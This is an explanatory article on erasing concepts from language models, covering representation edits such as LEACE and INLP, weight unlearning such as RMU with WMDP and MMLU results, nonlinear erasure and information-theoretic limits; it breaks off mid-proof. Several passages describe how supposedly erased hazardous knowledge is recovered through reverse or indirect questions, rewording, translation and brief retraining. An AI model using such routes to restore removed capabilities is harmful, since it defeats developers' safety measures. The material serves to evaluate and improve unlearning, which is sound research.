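# Can a Concept That a Classifier Can Identify Be Cleanly Erased from a Language Model?

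## What does it mean to erase a concept from a language model?

Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one subject or attribute from a trained language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and the technology behind chatbots) without changing anything else. Developers may want to do this because a person demands that a company delete their data, a novelist objects that a model recites her books, or a government worries that a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious. Developers could retrain the model from scratch without the offending texts, but this is usually far too expensive. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, put the original training of Llama2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, at more than 184,000 graphics-processor hours. Researchers therefore look for ways to edit the model they already have.

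### Representations, weights and probes

To process the sentence "Mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell," a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which computes new vectors from the previous layer's. This makes the vector for "powerhouse" depend on the earlier word "mitochondria." The vector the model computes for a text at a given layer is the text's representation there, or X for short, and nobody assigned meanings to its individual numbers.

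The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that the layers multiply by in their computations. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text, whereas X changes with each sentence and is discarded when the computation ends. The weights store whatever the model has learned about mitochondria, and this knowledge appears in X only when it is relevant to the text.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a label from representations. Suppose the aim is to remove dangerous virology. The concept label, C, is "yes" for texts that contain dangerous virology and "no" for all others. There is also a wanted label, W, which should stay readable, such as whether a text is about biology. For the mitochondria sentence, C is "no" and W is "yes". To build a probe for C, a researcher collects labelled texts, records X for each at one layer, and fits a classifier,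 usually a linear one, which multiplies each number in X by some factor, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the probe does well on new texts, X carries information about C in an easily readable form. If it does badly, X may still carry that information, because a more complicated classifier might succeed. Dangerous virology is part of biology, so every text with C also has W, and this overlap will make it harder to erase C while keeping W readable.

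### Two jobs that share a name

The first kind of erasure edits a model's representations. A researcher changes a representation X into X′ so that probes can no longer detect the concept C in it, and tries to change the rest of X as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, does this with a formula that prevents every linear classifier from detecting C, without changing the model's weights. The concept is typically an attribute like gender, which a system that guesses people's professions should not use.

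The second kind of erasure is unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes erasure from parameters from erasure from representations.

Removing a label from a model's representations and removing the model's knowledge of the concept are separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other. An edit can hide the gender of the person in a biography without removing the model's knowledge of what gender is, and switching the edit off makes the label detectable again. Conversely, a model could lose its detailed knowledge of viruses while a probe still easily recognised texts about them.

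In practice the two overlap. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes methods that train an auxiliary classifier to detect an attribute and then adjust the model until that classifier fails. People sometimes also use "unlearning" for a third activity, which is leaving the weights unchanged and preventing the model from outputting the information. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) calls this "functional forgetting". Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a similar distinction between removal and suppression. They say that nobody can find the entry for one training text among a model's parameters and delete it, because a model is not a database.

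### Three ways to change the weights

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set stands for what the model should lose, and the retain set for what it should keep.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next token of each training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of these adjustments on the forget set, so that its tokens become less probable. However, most tokens in any text have little to do with its subject. In an example from Eldan and Russinovich, Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Penalising the word "Harry" there mostly damages the model's ability to predict what follows "my name is". To limit such damage, researchers often add ordinary training on the retain set.

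Eldan and Russinovich's method, which other researchers call WHP after the paper's title, retrains the model on generic substitute answers. For every token in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model that had never seen the books would predict, combining two approaches. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and lowered the scores of words that this copy favoured more strongly than the original did. Second, they had GPT-4 list about 1,500 telltale expressions with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and recorded what the model predicted after the reworded version of each passage. They then trained the model on the original passages with the substitutes as the correct answers, which took about one hour of processor time. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after the words "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero.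 The score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.560.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It changes weights, but it does so by aiming at representations. At one chosen layer, training minimises the sum of two terms:

average of ‖X′ − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖X′ − X‖² over the retain set

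Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes the representations of forget texts towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps those of retain texts where they were. An earlier version pushed towards a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues found that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from the size of the resulting vectors. Later layers cannot process such vectors properly. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) finds that the push lowers the model's confidence in any particular next token, so the model produces wrong answers or nonsense.

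### WMDP and MMLU

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by specialists: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The test is called a proxy because it covers the precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and topics closely related to it. The writers left out the most sensitive material to avoid publishing a manual for causing harm.

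The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It covers 57 subjects with at least 100 multiple-choice questions in each, and chance accuracy is again 25%. People recruited online without special training got 34.5%, and the paper estimates expert-level accuracy at roughly 90%. Unlearning papers usually report that a model's WMDP score fell and its MMLU score did not.

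Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, fit that pattern at first sight.

| Test (% correct) | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |

Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge drops most of the way to chance, while the MMLU average falls by one point. That average covers 57 subjects, so a large drop in one of them barely changes it. The edited model scores at about chance on ordinary virology, and it loses about five points on college biology, the subject the mitochondria sentence belongs to.

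### Distributed, entangled and implicit knowledge

Some knowledge looks likely to resist this kind of editing, for reasons that are easy to confuse.

Distributed knowledge is knowledge that many neurons, layers or parameters store together. Suppose that one layer connects Paris with France, a later one supplies the idea of a capital, and other layers partly duplicate both. The model may then still be able to name the capital of France after any one of these layers is damaged. RMU adjusts the weights of only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may therefore obscure knowledge more than remove it. Changing every layer does not guarantee removal either. According to *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of texts) alters many parameters unrelated to the target knowledge and still often leaves that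 knowledge intact.

Entangled knowledge shares representations or parameters with other knowledge. Virology is the standard example, because a model uses much of the same knowledge about proteins, membranes and genes to explain how a dangerous virus enters a cell as it does to explain a vaccine. The fall in the virology score is consistent with entanglement but does not prove it. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as their retain set, so the training did not distinguish harmless virology from hazardous virology. A better retain set might have prevented some of the fall. It is also not obvious where to draw the line between the two, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, lists deciding what to erase and what to preserve among the field's persistent problems.

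Implicit knowledge is knowledge that no single training text states but that the model can infer or apply. For example, a model will probably answer sensibly if asked whether it is wrong to read a diary that a sleeping stranger has left open on a train, although quite possibly no text in its training data discusses the case. The answer draws on many texts about privacy, trust and strangers, so there is no single text to delete. This is a problem even for retraining from scratch without the unwanted texts, which researchers commonly treat as the gold standard of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that this method can remove discrete pieces of data but cannot target a pattern that a model has learned across many of them. Their examples are the character Spiderman and the general idea of how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

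### What "clean" requires

An erasure is clean if it removes the target concept completely without damaging anything else in the model, and if both results hold up under tests stronger than direct questions.

Failing the first condition leaves residual knowledge, and failing the second causes collateral damage. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call these failures under-forgetting and over-forgetting, and observe that over-forgetting is harder to check. The facts to forget can be listed, even though each can be phrased in endless ways, but nobody can list everything else the model should still know.

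Their experiment shows that asking only direct questions can make facts look erased when the model still knows them. They took 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under any of several wordings. After unlearning with RMU, one of the methods, the model still knew 4% of the facts when tested with direct questions, down from 92%. The figure was 80% when indirect questions were added, and 100% when the model was tested with reverse questions.

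Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, did much better, leaving 4% of the facts known on the harshest combination of questions. But it trains the model to decline to answer, so a low score is mainly evidence that the model declines reliably.

They also revealed damage that a general test would probably miss. One question asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". The unedited model correctly answered L, but after every method except JensUn++ the model gave a wrong answer or gibberish. The question has nothing to do with the disaster, but the word "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set.

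*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents ELM, a method that uses the model itself as the classifier, and sets out four criteria close to these conditions. "Innocence" is the absence of target knowledge, "specificity" is the preservation of other abilities, "robustness" is resistance to deliberate attack, and "seamlessness" is the ability to still write fluently when the erased subject comes up. RMU does poorly on seamlessness. The gibberish it produces does not mean that knowledge remains, but it is a form of damage, and anyone who sees it can tell that something has been removed.

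Several tests are stronger than direct questions. A tester can reword a question or translate it, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models leaked information that way. A tester with access to the model's internals can also use probes. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their edited models, and the probes scored only slightly above chance. This is evidence in RMU's favour, though only for linear probes. The harshest common test is relearning, in which the tester briefly trains the edited model and measures how fast the lost knowledge returns, compared with a model that never had it. Li and colleagues ran a simple form of this test, without the comparison, on a model edited with an early version of their method, and further training on the cybersecurity forget set brought the WMDP score back.

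Researchers have since developed many more methods, but it is still hard to meet all the conditions at once. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods, including gradient ascent and RMU, on three models of up to 32 billion parameters. It found a trade-off among how much a model forgot, how well the forgetting withstood attempts to reverse it, and how well the model could still reason.

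## What is left after a concept is hidden from linear classifiers?

Researchers who edit a model's representations and leave its weights alone can prove some things about the result. For example, they can prove in a few lines that the LEACE formula hides a concept from every linear classifier. But nonlinear classifiers often recover the concept from the edited representations.

Many of the experiments use the same collection of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Gender is the concept label C, and profession is the wanted label W. A model, often BERT (a language model Google released in 2018), turns each biography into a vector X. The goal is to edit X into a vector X′ from which a probe can predict the profession but not the gender.

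### From repeated projection to LEACE

A linear classifier's weighted sum measures how far X extends in one direction, so removing X's component in that direction makes the classifier useless. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used this in *Null It Out* to develop iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict C, remove from every X the component along the classifier's direction, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing the most common label.

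They first tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly before the edit, and scored 49.3% after 35 rounds. Gender occupied many directions. A linear classifier still scored 80.7% after they removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", but 54.4% after they removed ten directions that INLP had learned.

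Each round also removes a direction that may carry other information. When Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's biography vectors, which have 768 numbers each, the accuracy of predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the rounds with a single projection along the line joining the two class means (the average X of each group). This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the similarities between unrelated words. *LEACE* then proved why one projection is enough and derived the smallest possible edit.

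### Why equal means defeat every linear classifier

A linear probe turns X into a score, w·X + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average loss, where the loss is a penalty for scores that disagree with the true label. The usual losses are convex, meaning that their curve never bends downwards when plotted against the score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is therefore at least as large as the loss at the average score.

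Now suppose that X has the same mean, m, for texts with the concept and for texts without it.

1. For texts with the concept, the average loss is at least the loss at their average score, by Jensen's inequality.
2. Because the score is linear in X, their average score is simply the score of their mean, w·m + b.
3. Texts without the concept have the same mean, so their average score is also w·m + b, and the same bound applies to them.
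4. The probe's total loss is therefore at least that of a rule that ignores the text and always outputs the number w·m + b.

This holds for every w and b, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess, a property *LEACE* calls linear guardedness.

Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between X and C. If C is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and p is the share of texts that have it, then for each number Xᵢ in the vector:

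Cov(Xᵢ, C) = p(1 − p) × (mean of Xᵢ with the concept − mean of Xᵢ without it)

As long as both kinds of text exist, the left side is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Zero covariance is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose logistic regression, the most common linear probe, starts at the best constant guess, with w at zero. The slope of its loss with respect to w is then −Cov(X, C). If the covariance is not zero, moving w slightly in the covariance's direction lowers the loss, so the probe beats the constant guess.

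### The formula

Plenty of edits make the means equal. Setting every X to zero would do it. LEACE is the edit that does it with the smallest average squared change to X, among all edits that multiply X by a matrix and add a constant:

X′ = X − S⁻¹ P S (X − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the representations, and the three matrices correspond to three steps.

- Whiten: after subtracting μ, multiplying by S rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
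- Project: P picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with C. For a yes-or-no concept this is a single direction.
- Unwhiten: S⁻¹ returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it from X.

The whitening matters because the numbers in X are usually correlated. Suppose the first number is the sum of a concept signal, +1 or −1, and an unrelated topic signal, while the second number is the topic signal alone. The class means differ only in the first number. A plain projection sets the first number to zero, which also removes the topic signal from it. LEACE replaces the first number with a copy of the second, so only the concept signal disappears.

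LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear probes for gender to chance on BERT's representations of biographies, and the accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE and INLP differed more when the concept was a word's part of speech, with 18 possible tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations, while INLP removed 360 in twenty rounds and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than chance.

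LEACE is also closely related to a popular method of suppressing unwanted behaviour in chatbots, removing from X its component along the difference between the class means. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this method is LEACE when the data are already centred and white. They also note that developers can fold such edits into a model's weight matrices, so that they add no computation at run time. This turns an edit to representations into a change to the weights, but leaves whatever the other weights store about the concept unchanged.

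### What equal means leave behind

Suppose that X is a single number. It is +2 or −2, equally often, for texts with the concept, and 0 for texts without it. Both means are 0 and the covariance between X and the concept is zero, so P picks out no direction and LEACE leaves every X unchanged. But X² is 4 for every text with the concept and 0 for every other text, so a probe that can square its input classifies every text correctly. A neural network with two neurons, one active for positive numbers and the other for negative ones, can do the same, and the layers of a language model can easily do a computation like that.

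Even a linear rule does fairly well here when measured by accuracy rather than loss. With equally many texts with and without the concept, the rule "the concept is present if X is above 1" is right 75% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss, and under a convex loss this rule does no better than a constant guess. But Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guarding by accuracy, so these data count as guarded under the definition in *LEACE* but not under theirs.

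Real representations can also retain information that linear classifiers miss. After INLP reduced linear accuracy at predicting gender from the word vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows how a concept can survive LEACE in DINOv2, a vision model. The concept was the background of an image, and LEACE was applied at layer 9 during training, with all the model's weights free to change. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. A new linear probe at layer 9 scored 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. The activations for the two groups of images had the same mean but were spread out in different directions. Two layers later, linear probes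 worked again. This vision model got around the edit during training by encoding the concept nonlinearly, a possibility that *LEACE* had left open.

A concept can also survive within subgroups. Suppose the representations of nurses are +1 for women and −1 for men, those of surgeons are the reverse, and all four groups are the same size. The overall means for women and men are both 0, so the representations are linearly guarded, but a linear probe trained only on nurses can identify gender perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, and for fairness applications they trained each INLP classifier on the members of one randomly chosen profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted separate probes within each class of the wanted label and found that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within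 the classes.

This probably explains part of the bias that LEACE left in the biographies. The classifier recognised the true professions of women and men at different rates, and LEACE reduced the root-mean-square gap across professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Guardedness over the whole dataset does not require that gap to be zero.

### Concept scrubbing

Later layers can make a hidden concept linearly readable again, so one response is to erase it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Researchers have to edit the layers in order, because an edit at one layer changes the representations at all later ones. They fit LEACE at the first layer, apply it, pass the edited representations to the second layer, fit LEACE again there, and so on to the last layer. INLP is too destructive for this, because applying it at many layers makes the model produce gibberish.

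The experiment scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia models, using about four million tokens to fit the edits and another four million to test them. It measured how well each model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. One comparison removed the same number of random directions. Another used SAL, an earlier method that also equalises the class means but does not whiten the data first. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

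| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions did almost no harm, so losing 17 dimensions per layer does not by itself explain the damage. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly readable part-of-speech information. That seems right, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL hides the same label from the same classifiers and does far more damage, so the damage depends on the method as well as the concept. LEACE may also do some damage beyond removing the concept. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would, and it seems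 unlikely that a model would do that badly if it had lost only its grammatical categories.

Part of speech is also about as broad as a concept can be, since every word has one. The paper calls for tests on much narrower concepts and tests of whether the scrubbed model behaves as expected.

### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can find

Since X² reveals the concept in the example with +2, −2 and 0, one remedy is to add X² to the vector as an extra number. The class means then differ again, at 4 and 0, and a linear method can remove the difference. Kernel methods do this with many extra numbers at once. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors that is equivalent to expanding each vector with, for example, all squares and products of its numbers, and then comparing the expanded vectors linearly.

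In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from GloVe word vectors in this way. Their method removes the linear dependence on C in the expanded space, then trains a small network to translate the result back into ordinary vectors. Before the edit, classifiers with every kind of kernel recovered gender more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel as the eraser averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But the edit gave little protection against other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

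The edit removed little else, since in a separate test using BERT on biographies, accuracy at predicting profession fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. This small drop is less reassuring than it sounds, because an edit that leaves a concept 97% readable has not removed much.

Density matching goes further and tries to make the whole distribution of X′ the same for both groups. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection, LEOPARD, to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar texts are within each group with how similar they are across groups. With the kernel they use, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. The better version first applies a form of LEACE, because approximately matching the distributions does not guarantee that the means match.

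They tested the result with neural-network probes. On BERT's representations of biographies, the probes originally recovered gender 99.4% of the time and profession 80.0% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 53.5% of the time for gender and 33.5% for profession.

| Dimensions kept (of 768) | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, before the edit | 99.4% | 80.0% |
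| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Removing the last 1.8 points of gender accuracy lowered profession accuracy by more than eleven points. This may be partly because LEOPARD can only delete whole directions. If a direction encodes both gender and profession in some nonlinear combination, deleting it removes information about both.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that can transform the space nonlinearly. Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which sums the squared covariances between pairs of smooth functions, one of X′ and one of C. In the one-dimensional example, X² would be one of these functions. With suitable kernels, the sum is zero only if X′ and C are statistically independent, in which case no classifier could predict C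 from X′ better than a constant guess.

The method alternates between two steps. First it trains a small neural network to make its output less dependent on C while keeping it dependent on the original representation and, where labels are available, on W. Then it looks for functions of that output that covary with the information worth keeping but not with C, and passes their values to the next round. Progress slows toward the end. On BERT representations of biographies, without profession labels, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, but going from 60% to chance took more than five minutes.

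Akbari and colleagues tested each edited set with ten probes and counted only the best score. Three of the probes were neural networks and seven were support vector machines, classifiers that can use a kernel to draw curved boundaries. Obliviator brought the best score close to chance on the biographies and on two collections of tweets. With the best earlier methods, the score stayed 8 to 14 points above chance.

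How much of W survived depended on the data. On tweets with equal shares of two dialects in each sentiment class, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when the best dialect probe's accuracy had fallen to 55%. Sentiment accuracy fell much further when dialect and sentiment were correlated, as the next section discusses.

The trade-off also depended on the model that produced the representations. On the biographies, it was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT, and better for the newer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. With DeepSeek's representations, and with profession labels available during erasure, gender accuracy fell to chance while profession accuracy dropped only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that more capable models keep gender and profession better separated, and that the trade-off reflects how each model arranges information more than a fixed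 link between the two in the world.

This is encouraging, though it rests on four models and one dataset. The newer models also have longer vectors (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2), which alone might account for some of the improvement.

*MANCE* (2026), a newer method along these lines, can run on top of LEACE, or on top of LEACE plus a step that matches covariances, and then repeatedly edits the representations against a nonlinear probe. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports gender accuracies of 54.3% to 56.8% on the biographies for three additional kinds of probe, where guessing gives 53.7%, and profession accuracies of 73.3% to 75.4%. If those figures hold up on other data, erasing gender nonlinearly sacrifices much less profession accuracy than LEOPARD's results suggested. The comparison is rough because the two papers may not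 have used identical versions of the data.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe may mean only that the probe is bad at finding the information. When Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified version of their own method, their neural-network probes scored at chance, which would normally count as successful erasure. But a support vector machine recovered gender about 80% of the time, and so did neural networks retrained on the same representations compressed into fewer dimensions. The first networks had failed because they were hard to train, not because the information was gone.

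A support vector machine can miss a concept that a neural network detects. On the word vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues edited with INLP in 2020, a support vector machine scored at chance and a neural network scored 85%. The ranking of probes can also change between datasets, even with the same eraser. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, a probe that copies the labels of the nearest neighbours was the weakest of three on one collection of tweets and the strongest on another, where it scored 57.3% against 52.9% for a neural network.

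A failed probe shows only that the concept is protected against the family of classifiers tested, on the data used in the test. The restriction to the tested data is easy to forget because a theorem sounds universal. LEACE makes the means equal for the texts used to fit it. If someone fits it on English journal abstracts about virology, the means may well differ again for laboratory notes or Russian texts, and a linear probe would then work. Ravfogel and colleagues gave a similar warning about INLP, which assumes a large enough training sample from the same distribution as the texts it is later applied to.

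A probe's failure to find the concept is more informative when testers train several kinds of probe from scratch and report the best score, as the more recent papers do. Akbari and colleagues also test the probe on its training data. A large neural network can usually memorise the labels of its training examples even when it learns nothing general. After a full run of Obliviator, a network with five hidden layers came close to chance even on the examples it had trained on, which suggests that the two groups overlap.

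Probing cannot prove that a concept is absent from a representation. *LEACE* points out that the representation could in principle contain the concept in encrypted form, which no feasible probe would find. The paper also conjectures that blocking all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

How much this matters depends on what will use the edited representations. If a company feeds them to a single linear classifier that guesses professions, linear guardedness guarantees that the classifier's average scores will be the same for women and men, on data like that used to fit the edit. But a language model feeds them to its remaining layers, which are nonlinear and can compute X² as easily as a nonlinear probe can.

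## What must be lost when the concept is tied to something worth keeping?

Any edit that completely hides a concept also removes part of whatever is correlated with it, and information theory gives an upper limit on how much any edit can keep.

### The most a perfect edit can keep

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to identify X, and H(X|C) is the average number it takes if you already know C. The mutual information I(X′; X) is the number of bits that X′ provides about X. An edit is perfect if I(X′; C) = 0, which means that no classifier of any kind can learn anything about the concept from X′.

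Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, prove that a perfect edit keeps at most H(X|C) bits of the information in X. The proof starts from an identity:

I(X′; X) = I(X′; C) + I(X′; X|C) − I(X′; C|X)

The first term on the right is zero because the edit is perfect. The last is zero because the edit computes X′ from X alone, so X′ adds no information about C once X is known. The middle term is the information X′ provides about X when C is already known. It cannot exceed H(X|C), the uncertainty about X that remains given C.

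The paper assumes that X has finitely many possible values and that no value occurs both with and without the concept. X therefore determines C, and H(X|C) equals H(X) − H(C), so a perfect edit loses at least as many bits as the concept label contains. If the two groups overlapped, X would contain less information about C and the minimum loss would be smaller.

Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, one for a woman and one for a man in each of four professions. Identifying one of them takes three bits. If the gender is already known, four candidates remain and identifying one takes two bits, so an edit that hides gender perfectly can keep at most two of the three bits. An edit can reach this limit by giving the woman and the man in each profession the same X′. It can also reach it by giving the same X′ to the female nurse and the male surgeon, to the female surgeon and the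 male teacher, and so on around the list. Both edits hide gender perfectly and keep two bits about X, but the first keeps both bits about profession and the second keeps only one, because the limit applies to the total number of bits kept, whether or not they are useful.

An edit that always turns the same X into the same X′ can reach the limit only if the groups match, meaning that each has the same number of possible representations with the same set of probabilities. An edit that uses randomness can reach it even if the groups don't match. For example, it can replace X with a pair containing X and a random draw from the other group, always putting the same group first. In tests on artificial data, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method, which handles unmatched groups differently, reached the limit when the groups matched and fell short when they did not. They also erased gender from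 GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI's vectors for online comments. Those vectors were too long for them to measure the information in bits, so it is unclear how close any method came to the limit on real data.

The limit is mild for a single yes-or-no concept. A vector of 768 numbers carries far more than one bit about a biography, and gender accounts for at most one of those bits. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* describes an ideal case in which nothing else is lost. It assumes that X combines C with other content that is independent of C. One network turns X into X′, and a second reconstructs X from X′ and C. If X′ is independent of C and the reconstruction is exact, X′ contains H(X|C) bits, which is all of the other content.

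On BERT's vectors for biographies, the method kept 13 to 18 points more profession accuracy than Obliviator at about the same gender accuracy. A good part of the damage in earlier experiments therefore came from the methods rather than from any limit on what can be kept. But the paper also notes that if the other content is correlated with C, no edit can hide C and keep all of that content.

### What survives of a correlated label

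The same reasoning limits how much a perfect edit can keep about a wanted label W:

I(X′; W) ≤ I(X′; W and C together) = I(X′; C) + I(X′; W|C) = I(X′; W|C) ≤ H(W|C)

The first step holds because X′ provides at least as much information about two labels as about one of them. I(X′; C) is zero because the edit is perfect. The remaining term is at most H(W|C), the uncertainty about W that is left once C is known.

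If W and C are both evenly split yes-or-no labels that agree 90% of the time, H(W|C) is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. At most 0.47 of the one bit of information about W can remain after C is erased.

In this case, even 0.47 bits is more than a perfect edit can keep. Take 100 texts with C, of which 90 have W, and 100 texts without C, of which 10 have W. A perfect edit has to make the two groups indistinguishable, for example by giving each text in one group the same X′ as a partner in the other. It can pair 10 texts that have W with 10 others that have W, and 10 that lack W with 10 others that lack it. Each of the remaining 80 pairs joins a text that has W to one that does not. X′ then reveals W for 40 of the 200 texts and leaves even odds for the other 160. This averages 0.2 bits per text, the most any perfect edit can keep.

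The best possible accuracy at predicting W from X′ is 60%, little better than guessing. A classifier that uses X′ must predict W equally often for both groups, although 90% of one group and 10% of the other have W. However often it does so, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 80%, so its average error rate is at least 40%.

Erasing a rare concept removes much less information. If half of all texts are about biology and one text in a hundred is about dangerous virology, H(W|C) is 0.99 bits, so hiding the virology could preserve almost all the information about whether a text concerns biology. The information is lost from the few dangerous texts, which must look no more biological than the average text.

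Akbari and colleagues varied the strength of the association between dialect and sentiment in their tweet data. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, and the rest were in Standard American English. Erasing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy more when the mix was more uneven. The researchers attribute this to their method estimating statistical dependence less accurately from uneven samples. But even with a perfect estimate, a classifier reading representations with dialect fully erased could get sentiment right at most 70% of the time on tweets with the same 80/20 mix.

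### Hiding a concept overall or within groups

Anyone who learns W also learns whatever W reveals about C. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call this fundamental leakage, and a representation that reveals W exactly cannot avoid it. They also prove that X′ cannot meet a perhaps more reasonable demand, that it reveal nothing about any other attribute beyond what W reveals. If no input's label is completely certain, a representation that is useful for W always reveals about as much about some other attribute as it does about W, in addition to what W itself reveals about that attribute.

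Hiding one attribute chosen in advance is easier, but it also involves a conflict. An edit can hide C linearly over the whole population, as LEACE does, by making the mean of X′ the same for texts with C and texts without it. Or it can hide C linearly within groups, by making those means equal among texts that have W and, separately, among texts that lack W. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when C and W are associated, no edit can do both and also keep a linear signal for W.

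The proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance between X′ and C into a part within the groups and a part between them:

Cov(X′, C) = q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here q is the share of texts that have W. Among texts with W, c₁ is the covariance between X′ and C, r₁ is the share that have C, and m₁ is the mean of X′. Among texts without W, the same quantities are c₀, r₀ and m₀.

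1. Hiding C over the whole population makes the left side zero.
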